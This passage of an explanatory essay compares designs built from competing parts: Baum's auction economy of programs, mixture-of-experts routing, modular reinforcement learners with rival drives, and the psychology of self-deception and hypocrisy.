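Builder and Wrecker are closer to real subagents than Selfridge's demons are, because telling Wrecker more about the tower wouldn't make it want the tower to stand. But their goals are compatible over a longer period, since a taller tower makes a better crash. If Play could schedule Builder first and Wrecker afterwards, both would do better than if they fought over each block.

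### Arbitration by price

Minsky's theory leaves open how a society of agents could learn which of them should have control. The computer scientist Eric Baum proposed an answer in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), in which small programs bid for the right to act. The highest bidder pays its bid to the program that acted before it, makes its move, and then sells control to the highest bidder in the next round. Whichever program is in control when the machine earns a reward keeps the reward.

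Suppose a machine earns 100 for finishing a stack of blocks, which takes three moves. Program A pays the machine 10 for the first turn and moves a block. The position is now more promising, so program B pays A 60 for the next turn and moves another. Program C pays B 90, finishes the stack and collects 100. A has gained 50, B 30 and C 10, and these gains plus the first payment add up to 100.

Now suppose program D knocks over nearly finished stacks. It outbids C by offering 95, pays B and scatters the blocks. The position is now no better than at the start, so the next bidder offers 10, and D has lost 85. After a few losses like this, D runs out of money and the machine deletes it. Competition also reduces A's large profit. A new program that makes the same opening move can bid 55 and still gain 5, so bids tend to rise towards what each position is worth.

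Under Baum's rules, programs can't create money, and no program can take control without paying whoever currently owns it. If the machine instead paid 100 to every program that had acted before a reward, a program could get rich by adding pointless moves. With the rules in place, he argued, each program's incentive is exactly to maximise the reward of the machine's owner. Dewatripont and Tirole's council couldn't give its neutral investigator such an incentive because it could pay only for decisions, whereas Baum's machine pays for results and the prices pass the payment back to the earlier steps.

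Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported in 2000 that an economy starting from random computer code learned to solve almost all random block-stacking problems with stacks up to 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed stacks of at most 8. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube. The approach didn't become a standard way to train machines, but Michael Chang and colleagues revisited it in 2020 in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*. In their auctions the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a program gains nothing by bidding more or less than its estimate of what control is worth.

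### Proposals, goals and a single purpose

| System | What decides | What each part has to go on | What the parts pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemonium | The loudest shriek | Measurements and its own weights | Nothing, they only make proposals |
| Subsumption | Wiring fixed by the designer | The messages on its input wires | Narrow tasks, such as keeping clear of objects |
| Society of Mind | The parts' superior, or its rivals if the quarrel lasts | Whatever its own job requires | Goals that can be incompatible |
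| Baum's economy | The highest bid | Features of the current position that its code tests | Profit |

Pandemonium clearly shows that parts of a system can compete without having rival goals. Its designer has one aim, to name letters correctly, and each demon's shriek is evidence about which letter it is. The decision demon compares this evidence much as a doctor compares possible diagnoses.

Subsumption is harder to classify. We can describe Runaway as wanting to get away from boxes, but information about the box would not change Wander's heading, because Wander has no input for it. Wander therefore fails the test of responding to new information, but for the same trivial reason a switch would. Brooks called the modules "agents each busy with their own solipsist world", but describing them as reflexes predicts the robot's behaviour equally well.

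Of the four designs, Baum's has the most selfish parts, but the owner still does well as long as the price of control reflects what the position is worth. This is consistent with Livnat and Pippenger's result. If a program gains by hurting the owner, the pricing is at fault. In Minsky's scheme, an agency's strength isn't tied to its value to the whole child, so the scheme doesn't guarantee that the right agency wins.

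### Mixture-of-experts networks

Many large language models now contain competing parts that resemble Selfridge's demons. The design goes back to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton. The paper combines several small networks, called experts, with a gating network that sets how much weight each one gets.

Jacobs and colleagues found that whether the experts specialise depends on how the network measures its error. Suppose the right answer is 10, expert A answers 9 and expert B answers 7, and the gate gives them equal weight, so the blended answer is 8. If training corrects the error in the blend, it pushes both experts up by the same amount until A answers 11 and B answers 9. A was nearly right and is now too high, because training adjusted it to compensate for B's error.

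They instead compared each expert with the right answer separately, and gave it a share of the training that depends on how well it did:

$$h_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(d - o_i)^2}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(d - o_j)^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the right answer, $o_i$ is the answer from expert $i$, and $p_i$ is the weight from the gate. A's share is about 98 per cent and B's is about 2 per cent, so A learns to handle cases like this one and B can get better at others. The experts compete for training, but no expert has a reward of its own, because the formula comes from minimising one measure of error for the whole network.

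Current models use the design to save computation. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, a router in each layer scores 128 experts for every token (a word or part of a word). The model runs the four highest-scoring experts and blends their outputs. It has about 117 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but uses only about 5 billion of them per token.

This design allows less conflict than Pandemonium does. Selfridge's demons all compute their shrieks before the decision demon chooses, whereas the router chooses before any expert runs. The 124 experts it does not select produce no output, and the network adds the outputs of the other four.

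There is a tension in training, though. An expert that does slightly better early on gets more tokens, improves faster and then gets more tokens still, until a few experts do most of the work and the others are useless. Designers therefore often add a penalty for uneven use. A common version is

$$L = N \sum_i f_i\, p_i$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that expert $i$ receives and $p_i$ is its average score from the router. With four experts, equal use gives a penalty of 1, and sending everything to one expert gives 4.

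Zihan Qiu and colleagues showed in January 2025, in *Demons in the Detail*, that the result depends on which tokens the penalty is calculated over. Suppose the router sends four texts, one each of computer code, poetry, law and chemistry, to four different experts. Over all four texts, every expert gets a quarter of the tokens, and the penalty is 1. If the training software calculates the penalty separately for each text, as it effectively does when it splits the training data into tiny batches, the penalty is 4 every time. The router then learns to spread the code evenly over all four experts, so none of them specialises in it. Qiu and colleagues found that calculating the penalty over a much larger batch improved the models' performance and made the experts more specialised.

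DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, relies mainly on a different method. When choosing which experts to run, it adds an adjustable number to each expert's score, lowering the number for overloaded experts and raising it for underused ones. The adjustment works rather like a price in Baum's economy, except that the experts don't pay it and can't go bankrupt.

Choosing experts for accuracy works against using them evenly, but the designers combine both measures in a single score and decide how much of one to give up for the other. Routing therefore involves competition but no conflict over goals. It is also unrelated to whether a model's written reasoning contains voices that argue, since the same routers process every voice. Experts would have different goals only if training rewarded them separately for different things, but they all learn from the same error signal.

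## Dulberg and colleagues: one learner against a team of rival learners

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues compared a single learner with a team of learners of the same total size. Both used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Each learner on the team had its own reward, unlike the experts in a mixture-of-experts network. The team did better. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a later paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, extended the comparison to changing worlds and larger numbers of needs. Selfridge and Brooks built competition into their machines by hand, but here each part learns from experience which actions to favour.

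### Q-values

Both systems learn Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total reward a learner can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$Q(s,a) = E\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ is the action, $r_1$ is the reward from the next step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and a meal worth 8 lies two steps to the north. Going north has a Q-value of 0.5 × 8 = 4. Going south first delays the meal until the fourth step, so its Q-value is 0.125 × 8 = 1.

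A learner starts with poor estimates and corrects them. Suppose it values the step north at 3, takes it, gets no reward and arrives where its best option is worth 8. It then discounts the 8 to 4 and moves its estimate for the step north from 3 towards 4. A deep Q-network produces these estimates with a neural network, because no table could hold an entry for every possible degree of hunger.

### Four needs in a small world

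Dulberg and colleagues built a grid with four resources, each concentrated at one corner of a square ten steps wide. The agent starts in the centre with four internal levels, one per resource, each at 0.5 with a target of 5. Every step lowers each level by 0.004, and the agent gains whatever it finds on the square it enters. It can move in four directions and detects only its own square and the eight around it, which contain almost no resources at the start. It has a single life of 30,000 steps to learn, and the resources never run out.

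The task is easy for an agent that knows the map. If each resource follows the standard bell curve, one step at its peak restores what the agent loses in about 40 steps, and a walk around the whole square takes 40 steps. The hard part is finding the corners and learning when to leave them.

The single learner gets one reward, which is the fall in its total drive. If $d_i$ is the distance of level $i$ from 5, the total drive $D$ and the drive $D_i$ of each separate learner are

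$$D = \sqrt{d_1^4 + d_2^4 + d_3^4 + d_4^4} \qquad D_i = \sqrt{d_i^4} = d_i^2$$

The team has four deep Q-networks, or modules, one for each need. A module's reward is the fall in its own drive. All four receive the same inputs as the single learner, including all four levels. To choose a move, the system adds up the modules' Q-values for each direction and takes the direction with the highest total. If the food module's Q-values are 6 for north and 2 for east, and the water module's are 1 and 4, the totals are 7 and 6, so the agent goes north. Both systems also make some moves at random. The share starts at 100 per cent and falls steadily to 1 per cent over a period that the experimenters set.

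The modules are more clearly rivals than the danger part of the one-bit animal, which might have behaved as it did because it lacked information. The food module receives the agent's exact thirst level as input and still learns to value only food.

### What the team did better

Dulberg and colleagues varied the period over which the share of random moves falls to 1 per cent, from 1 step to 10,000. The longest period gives about 5,000 random moves before the share reaches 1 per cent, and the shortest gives only about 300 in the agent's whole lifetime. The single learner kept improving as the period grew. The team performed about equally well at every length, and with the shortest period it matched or beat the best single learners.

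In another test, they ran 50 copies of each system with a random period of 5,000 steps. The team settled near the right levels, while the single learner overshot them and took longer to stabilise. At step 15,000 the experimenters fixed the fourth level at 20, which neither system had encountered or could change. The team kept meeting the other three needs, but the single learner got worse at controlling them and did not clearly recover.

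The formula for total drive probably explains some of this failure. Suppose another need is 1 below its target, the remaining two are on target, and a step reduces the shortfall to 0.9. The module for that need gets a reward of 0.19 whatever the fourth level is. The single learner also gets 0.19 if the fourth level is on target. But a level stuck 15 above its target adds 15<sup>4</sup> = 50,625 under the square root, and the single learner then gets only about 0.0008 for the same step. The fixed level therefore removed nearly all of the single learner's reward for needs it could still meet. The single learner also had to deal with an unfamiliar input, but so did the modules.

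*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* reports the same pattern across various simulated environments. Teams explored without being told to, coped better when the environment changed, and maintained their levels well as the number of competing needs grew. The paper's analysis attributes the last two advantages to exploration and to a more efficient representation of the problem.

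### Why losing can help a module

A module learns from the agent's moves even when another module determined them. As Dulberg and colleagues put it, "exploitation from the perspective of one module is exploration from the perspective of another." When the water module outweighs the food module, for example, the agent walks to the water, and the food module learns what that corner offers, though its own estimates would never have led the agent there.

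A lone learner can get stuck more easily. If it finds the food corner early and has never found water, its estimates may favour staying near the food, where it gathers no evidence that they are wrong. Random moves are an inefficient way out. If 1 per cent of its moves are random, it makes ten random moves in a row only once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts, and random moves in different directions tend to cancel out.

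Bisin and Iantchev argued that conflict diversifies a population of animals, but their model didn't show that a conflicted animal has more descendants. In Dulberg and colleagues' model, conflict benefits the conflicted agent itself, within its own lifetime.

The agent explores only places that some module has a reason to visit. If a fifth resource lay far from the routes between the other four, no module would lead the agent there until the agent had already come across it. Rival drives can also reduce exploration. Mahajan (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, combines several value functions so that an agent explores cautiously, and finds a trade-off between safety and efficiency. A module that learned only about injury would presumably keep an agent away from dangerous corners, even if one of them had the only water.

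The other proposed advantage is that each module has less to learn. Suppose food is 3 below its target and a bite brings it to 2.9 below. The food module gets a reward of 0.59, whatever the other levels are. The single learner also gets 0.59 if the other needs are on target, but only 0.28 if water is 4 below, so it has to learn how all four levels together affect the value of a bite. If we divide each level into ten bands, a module has to distinguish only the ten bands of its own need, while the single learner has to distinguish 10,000 combinations with four needs and 100 million with eight.

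That advantage doesn't require rival goals. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* trained networks to navigate with incomplete information about their position. A network with specialised modules learned better than less specialised ones, and its paths resembled those of well-trained monkeys. Its modules shared one task, with some estimating position and others choosing movements.

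### Whether a stronger single learner would catch up

The comparison was fair in several respects. Each system had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so each module was about a quarter the size of the single learner. Dulberg and colleagues searched for the single learner's best discount factor, 0.5, and gave the team the same value. Both systems also had the same learning rate and the same amount of memory for past steps.

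Two further controls would help isolate the effect of conflict, and the 2022 paper reports neither. One is a single learner whose reward is the sum of the four modules' rewards. This would remove the difference between the reward formulas, which matters even when no level is stuck. With food 3 short and water 1 short, improving water by 0.1 gives the water module a reward of 0.19 but gives the paper's single learner only 0.019, so that learner has a much stronger incentive to concentrate on the worst need.

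The other is a team of four networks that all learn from the total reward. Averaging several networks often improves estimates, because their errors partly cancel. If this team explored as well as the rival modules did, the benefit would come from having several learners rather than from their different goals.

The single learner also used a basic design from 2013. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) describes a stronger successor called Rainbow, which corrects a tendency to overestimate Q-values, represents situations better, estimates the full range of possible returns, and explores using adjustable noise inside the network, among other improvements. The noise is the most relevant improvement here because exploration was the plain learner's main weakness.

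No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tried Rainbow on the four-needs task, so we don't know whether it would close the gap. Judging only from the mechanisms, I would guess that better exploration would narrow the gap in small, stable worlds but help less with the growing number of combinations a single learner has to master as needs are added. A fair test would give the modules the same improvements.

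A single learner can at least manage tasks of this kind. The agent in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) learned where its resources were by exploring, guided only by its internal state. The paper cites Dulberg's team but uses one agent because it aims to imitate an autonomous animal.

### Adding up values on different scales

The team's way of choosing works only if the modules' Q-values are on comparable scales. Dulberg and colleagues ensured this by giving every module the same reward formula, target and starting level. The team therefore still needs the common scale that Spurrett describes, but applies it to predictions when choosing instead of to rewards.

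Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, use a rabbit in a grid world with food and a wolf to show what happens when reward scales differ. The rabbit's FindFood module earns 1 for eating and loses 0.1 on every other step. Its AvoidWolf module loses 1 for meeting the wolf and earns 0.1 on every other step. If someone else had written AvoidWolf with rewards ten times as large, it would learn the same preferences, but its Q-values would also be ten times as large. The table uses invented Q-values for a moment when the wolf is some distance away.

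| Step | FindFood | AvoidWolf | Sum | Sum with AvoidWolf × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the food | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| Away from the food | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 6.5 |

The rabbit goes for the food when the reward scales match, but runs from a distant wolf when AvoidWolf's scale is larger. In Simpkins and Isbell's experiment, multiplying AvoidWolf's rewards by ten significantly lowered the score of the agent that added up Q-values.

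A single learner has the same problem, because someone still has to decide how many points a meal is worth compared with an escape before adding them into one reward. The problem is harder for teams only when different people write the modules.

No rule for combining modules avoids every problem of this kind. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued in 2006 that modules choosing an action together are like people voting, so Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. According to Simpkins and Isbell, a good rule should have five properties: it works for any set of modules, it picks an action if every module prefers it, its choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available, its choice doesn't change if one module's Q-values are multiplied by a constant, and it doesn't let any one module always get its way. With three or more actions, no rule has all five.

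Majority voting among modules can fail to pick a winner. Suppose the food module ranks left above straight above right, the water module ranks straight above right above left, and the safety module ranks right above left above straight. Two of the three prefer left to straight, two prefer straight to right, and two prefer right to left, so every action loses to another. Adding up Q-values always produces a winner, but that winner depends on how each module scales its values.

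Simpkins and Isbell drop the rule against dictators. Their system, Arbi-Q, adds an arbitrator, a reinforcement learner with its own reward for the agent as a whole: 1 for eating, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. The arbitrator learns which module should choose the action in each situation. It ignores the size of the modules' Q-values, and the tenfold change didn't lower Arbi-Q's score.

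Because Arbi-Q lets one module choose, it never takes an action that is every module's second choice, even when that would be the best compromise. A designer also has to write a reward for the whole agent, just as for a single learner. Arbi-Q can still be easier to train than a single learner. On a grid of 25 squares, the rabbit, the wolf and the food have 15,625 possible arrangements. A single learner with four moves needs 62,500 Q-values, while an arbitrator that picks between two modules needs 31,250, and the modules need another 5,000.

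### Modules that expect to get their way

The team's choices also depend on how its modules account for later actions. Under Q-learning, each module calculates its values as if it would choose every later action itself, while under a related method called Sarsa, it learns from the action the whole agent actually takes next.

An agent might have food one step to its left and water one step to its right, each worth 10 to its own module. Taking either makes the other disappear, and the agent can also wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Q-learning food module values left at 10, right at 0 and waiting at 9, because Q-learning assumes the agent will go left on the next step. The water module has the mirror image of these values. The totals are 10 for left, 10 for right and 18 for waiting, so the agent waits, and because waiting changes nothing, it waits forever.

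Sarsa corrects this. Each time the agent follows one wait with another, both modules multiply their value for waiting by 0.9. After six full corrections, each value has fallen from 9 to about 4.8. Waiting is then worth less than 10 in total, so the agent takes the food or the water.

In 2003, Russell and Zimdars proved in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that choosing the action with the highest total value leads to the best policy for the whole if every subagent learns by Sarsa, while separate Q-learning leads to a worse one. The modules in Dulberg's team used Q-learning, so they had this flaw, but they still beat the single learner. The low discount factor probably helped by giving less weight to the future, where a module overestimates its control.

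The theorem also indicates that, with unlimited experience, a team of Sarsa learners ends up with the best policy for the sum of its modules' rewards. A single learner trained on that sum could reach the same policy. The team's advantage is therefore faster learning, which would last only while there was something left to learn. That could be indefinitely if the world keeps changing.

### How people walk through a room

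Summed Q-values also describe some human movement well. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, analysed 25 people walking through a virtual room of 8.5 by 7.3 metres that contained a path, blue spheres and red cubes. They were told to follow the path and, in some tasks, also to collect the spheres, avoid the cubes, or do both. Each person made four trips under each set of instructions.

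The model has one module for each of the three activities. A module values a step by the reward $r$ for reaching an object, discounted by the distance $d$ that would remain:

$$Q = r\,\gamma^{d}$$

The walker adds up these values over every nearby object. Each module has its own reward and discount factor, so the model can describe someone who is strongly averse to obstacles but only at close range. Suppose a step left would leave a sphere 2 metres away and a cube 1 metre away, while a step right would leave them 4 and 3 metres away. The sphere is worth 1 with a discount factor of 0.8, and the cube −1 with a factor of 0.3. Left is then worth 0.64 − 0.3 = 0.34 and right about 0.41 − 0.03 = 0.38, so the walker steps right. If the cube's factor were 0.2, left would be worth 0.44 and right 0.40, so the walker would step left.

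Zhang and colleagues estimated each person's rewards and discount factors from the recorded paths. The estimates predicted walking with high accuracy across people and tasks, and an artificial walker that used them reproduced complex human paths through new arrangements of objects.

This is good evidence that people evaluate parts of a scene separately and combine the results, but much weaker evidence that the parts are rivals. A single process that assigned values to spheres, cubes and the path and then added them would take the same steps. Zhang and colleagues justify the modules by the computation they save, since adding a module multiplies the work of a single learner but only adds to the work of a team.

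Like the Q-learning modules, their formula wrongly values each object as if the walker would head straight for it. A person who planned the whole route would notice that going to one sphere can mean giving up another. Ignoring this probably makes little difference in a room that takes a few seconds to cross.

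## Hypocrisy and self-deception: the press-secretary model and its experiments

The modules in Dulberg and colleagues' team all receive the same information but learn to value different things. The psychologist Robert Kurzban argues that parts of the human mind also have different information. In *Modularity and the Social Mind* (2007), written with Athena Aktipis, and in his 2010 book *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*, he proposed that the part that speaks to other people lacks some of the information that guides behaviour, and that this often benefits the person.

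The idea depends on informational encapsulation, which means that a system can't use information held elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in arrowheads turned backwards. The second line looks longer even after you have measured both. You can know that the lines are equal while your visual system represents them as unequal, because the measurement never reaches the system that judges length.

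Kurzban and Aktipis extend this to social life. They describe a set of mechanisms, the social cognitive interface, whose function is to influence what other people think of us. Its representations must be plausible, but they needn't be accurate or consistent with what the mind stores elsewhere. The book compares these mechanisms to a government's press secretary. If the government has secretly sold weapons to both sides in a war, a press secretary who doesn't know can sincerely deny it, while one who knows must lie, confess or refuse to answer. The government therefore has a reason to keep its press secretary out of some meetings.

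Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who brought mental modules into cognitive science, summarised the model in a hostile review of *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* for the London Review of Books. In his summary, the modules compete to control what the press secretary announces. The press secretary tries to reconcile their contradictions, usually unconvincingly, because the modules share so little.

### A promotion

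Suppose Carla has to promote either Dan, a friend who always supports her in meetings, or Ed, whose work is slightly better. She has often said that promotions should depend only on merit.

On work alone, Dan deserves 6 points and Ed 7. But the systems in Carla's mind that track allies add 3 points for Dan, so he seems the stronger candidate by 9 to 7, and she promotes him without knowing where the extra points came from.

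A colleague then asks Carla why she chose Dan. The part of her mind that answers has access to the personnel files, the company's rules and the choice itself, but not to the 3 points. It looks for a difference in Dan's favour and finds that he gives better presentations. Carla offers this as her reason and believes it, so nothing in her face or voice suggests a lie.

A month later, another manager promotes a friend, and Carla calls it favouritism. She has no ally among the candidates, so nothing distorts her judgement. Her preference for friends and her rule against favouritism both worked normally, and she is a hypocrite because no part of her mind compared them. If Ed asked her to score both candidates in writing, she would have to explain the gap. She might then decide that presentations matter more than she had thought.

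### Deceiving yourself to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested why such ignorance might evolve in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If animals deceive each other, natural selection favours those that can spot deception. That in turn favours deceivers who are unaware that they are deceiving, since awareness shows in subtle signs. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, says that Trivers's sentence making this argument might have more profundity per word than any other in the social sciences.

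Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) give the fullest statement of the theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*. They argue that, besides hiding the signs of deceit, self-deception spares people the mental effort of lying and can reduce their punishment if others discover the falsehood. It also lets people display more confidence than they should have, which brings social advantages.

The first of these benefits may be small. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined many lie-detection experiments in 2006 and found that people believed 53 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of true statements. Suppose a speaker gains 10 if the audience believes a false claim and loses 10 if it doesn't. A deliberate liar gains 0.6 on average, and someone who sincerely believes the claim gains 2.2. Self-deception is then worth 1.6, which bad decisions based on the false belief could easily wipe out. If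 the audience punished sincere mistakes half as much as lies, self-deception would be worth about 3.6. The experiments mostly involved strangers with little at stake, so friends who can ask questions may well detect more lies.

False beliefs would do less damage in a mind like the one Kurzban describes. If only the part that speaks has the false belief, the rest can keep acting on the true one. Carla could tell everyone that Dan is the better worker and still give the difficult projects to Ed.

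Trivers's theory explains why the errors tend to flatter, which a division of information alone does not. A speaking system that merely lacked information would be as likely to miss good news about the person as bad news. His theory also predicts that people will become more biased when they have someone to persuade. Kurzban's model explains how one person can be both deceiver and deceived, and why people give false reasons even when they have nothing to gain. Each account includes elements of the other, though. Kurzban and Aktipis give their speaking system the function of making a good impression, and von Hippel and Trivers separate conscious from unconscious memories and attitudes, and automatic from controlled processes, to explain how one person can play both roles.

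Kurzban (2011), in *Two problems with “self-deception”*, accepts that being wrong can be a good strategy in social life but doubts that there is a single self to deceive. In the promotion example, he would presumably say that some of Carla's systems represent Dan accurately and one doesn't, and that adding a "self" explains nothing more.

### When a false belief is the right design

Pinker defends Trivers's theory of self-deception but thinks psychologists apply it too widely. He reserves the term for a system with two representations of the same thing, one accurate and one systematically wrong. The part with the accurate representation must also control what the other part receives. A thermostat that reads too high is inaccurate but not self-deceived, because it has only one representation of the temperature.

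He also argues that a false belief is a poor way to change your behaviour. If you always dress too warmly for the temperature on your thermometer, you could adjust it to read 70°F when it is really 65°F, and you would then dress correctly. But on a night when it is really 30°F, the thermometer would read 35°F, and you would leave your potted plants outside, where the frost would kill them. Changing your rule about when to wear a sweater would solve the problem without affecting the plants.

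The same reasoning applies to the common claim that optimism is useful because it motivates people. In Pinker's example, a venture has a 35 per cent chance of success and is worth trying. A person who acts only when the chance seems higher than 50 per cent would try it if she were deluded into thinking the chance was 70 per cent, but it would be better to give her an accurate belief and a threshold of 30 per cent. Suppose she can also buy insurance that costs 50 and pays 100 if the venture fails. The insurance is worth 65 to her, so she should buy it. If she believes the chance of failure is only 30 per cent, she will refuse it and miss an average gain of 15.

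A false belief can help a speaker persuade an audience, because other people respond to the belief's effects on the speaker's voice and face. Adjusting a private decision rule wouldn't have the same effect on them. But the speaker still needs accurate information to make decisions, so the best design has two representations, one that influences other people and one that guides the speaker's own decisions. This is close to Kurzban's press-secretary model. To show that people have this design, experiments would need to find that they misrepresent something, that they do so more when it helps them with an audience, and that they keep an accurate representation elsewhere in their minds.

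### Explanations without the facts

The best-known evidence for an uninformed speaker comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. Each half then receives images from the opposite side of the visual field, and usually only the left half can speak. In 1978, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described showing a patient, P.S., a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left. He had to choose matching pictures, and he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel with his left, which the right half of the brain controls. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

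The half of P.S.'s brain that controlled speech had not seen the snow. He gave a reason for the shovel that fitted the information that half had, instead of admitting that he couldn't explain it. Gazzaniga called the system that produces such explanations the interpreter, and psychologists call the explanations confabulation.

Researchers have studied few split-brain patients in depth, and the division may be less complete than it first seemed. Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that two patients could say whether and where an object had appeared anywhere in the visual field, although they couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. This makes it harder to treat the two halves of the brain as separate minds, but it doesn't refute the evidence that patients confabulate.

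People with intact brains also explain choices they didn't make. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to pick the more attractive face from pairs of photographs. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and sometimes praised features that only the rejected face had. The same group later found similar results with jams and political opinions.

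These experiments support Kurzban's claim that people explain themselves from limited information, much as language models can give reasons that differ from the process that produced their answers. But P.S. and the people in the photograph experiment had nothing to hide, so their mistakes don't show that the mind keeps damaging facts from the part that speaks.

### Coins, mirrors and mental load

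Daniel Batson and colleagues tested hypocrisy more directly in 1997. Participants assigned one task to themselves and another to a stranger who would never know how they had decided. One task could earn raffle tickets, and the other was dull and earned nothing. In one version, the instructions suggested that flipping a coin would be fair, and ten of the twenty participants flipped the coin provided. Nine of those ten gave themselves the better task, as did nine of the ten who hadn't flipped.

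In ten tosses, a fair coin favours the flipper nine or more times only about 1 per cent of the time. If five of the ten flippers had lost, four of those five must have ignored or reinterpreted the result. The flippers nevertheless rated their decision as more moral than those who had not flipped rated theirs. They could say they had used a coin to decide, even though it had barely affected the decision.

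Some participants who flipped a coin to assign the tasks might have been unclear about which side meant what, so Batson's group labelled the sides in a later study. About 85 per cent of flippers still took the better task. When participants sat facing a mirror and the experimenters had reminded them of fairness, flippers gave the better task to themselves and to the stranger equally often. Batson proposed that people can appear moral to themselves by not comparing their actions with their own standards, and that a mirror makes them compare the two.

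Batson's groups were small, and the size of the effect is doubtful. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, 2019) combined 90 experiments in which more than 44,000 participants could earn more by misreporting a private result, such as a die roll. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For a coin flip, that would mean about 62 per cent claiming the better side. The comparison is rough, because Batson's flippers didn't have to report anything, but it suggests that 90 per cent is unusually high. Many of the people who misreport in such experiments are also probably just lying, without deceiving themselves.

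Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno used a similar choice to look for the accurate representation. In their 2007 experiment, participants could take either a short, easy task or a long, tedious one and leave the other for someone else. Most took the easy task, and they rated their choice as fairer than other participants did when watching a stranger make the same one.

In 2008 Valdesolo and DeSteno asked some participants to keep a string of digits in mind while they rated fairness. Under this load, people judged themselves as harshly as others judged a stranger. This suggests that they had an unflattering view of their own behaviour all along and needed mental effort to replace it with a kinder one. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to meeting Pinker's requirement for two representations. It also appears to conflict with the claim that self-deception saves effort,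 although a person might do the work once, when forming the excuse, and save effort each time they repeat it.

Both experiments had small samples, and there are few direct replications. Cognitive load might also have kept participants from thinking of legitimate excuses that applied only to them, such as being late for a class. In that case, the harsher rating would be less accurate.

An older experiment shows how hard it is to demonstrate a hidden accurate representation. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim reported in 1979 that when people failed to recognise recordings of their own voices, their skin still responded as if part of them had recognised the voice. William Douglas and Keith Gibbins found in 1983 that people respond in much the same way to the voices of acquaintances. Few people have a motive to deceive themselves about an acquaintance's voice, so the pattern may only show that skin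 responses are more sensitive than conscious recognition.

### Beliefs that follow the audience

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, tested Trivers's prediction in two experiments with 688 people in total. Participants first took a difficult test. The experimenters then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before those conversations, everyone estimated their own performance. Those told about the money were significantly more overconfident than the others, even though no audience would see these estimates.

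The experiments also tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. The researchers gave participants partly random feedback on their performance, which made some more confident than others without good reason. Those participants were more persuasive in the conversations that followed. This fits Trivers's theory well, as does the finding that people become more confident when they expect to persuade others.

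In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, van der Weele and Egon Tripodi studied the question at two international debating competitions. The organisers assign debaters at random to argue for or against a motion, so any difference between the two sides must come from the assignment or from chance. Debaters' factual beliefs, attitudes and confidence in the strength of the position all shifted towards the side they had to defend. The researchers had registered the design in advance and gave participants financial incentives to answer truthfully. The shift appeared before the debates began, and hearing the other side's arguments didn't remove it.

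The debating study supports the laboratory result in a more natural setting, with people unusually practised at arguing either side. It doesn't establish that the shift in belief makes them better debaters, because the shift may be a side effect of spending their preparation time thinking of arguments for one side. Either way, a committee that relies on opposed advocates can't assume that those advocates privately know how weak their own cases are.

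In a 1995 bargaining experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same documents about a motorcycle accident and had them negotiate a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. When participants knew their role before reading, plaintiffs predicted that a judge would award about $18,500 more than defendants predicted. When they learned their role only after reading, the gap was about $7,000. Pairs who knew their roles before reading also failed to settle more often, in 28 per cent of cases compared with 6 per cent, although failing to settle reduced what both sides earned.

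The timing matters for Pinker's test. If people formed an accurate impression of the case and then hid it from the part of the mind that speaks, reading first should have made little difference. The larger gap suggests that much of the bias arose while they were reading, so there may have been no accurate impression to hide.

### Fodor's objections

Fodor's theory of modules is much narrower than Kurzban's. According to *The modular mind and psychiatry*, Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind* described modules as fast, automatic systems that each handle one type of information and use nothing from outside their domain. He also expected them to have a fixed place in the brain and break down in characteristic ways. He thought perception worked like this, while reasoning and decision-making used general-purpose processes. On his theory, a system that chooses which excuse to offer would be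 general-purpose.

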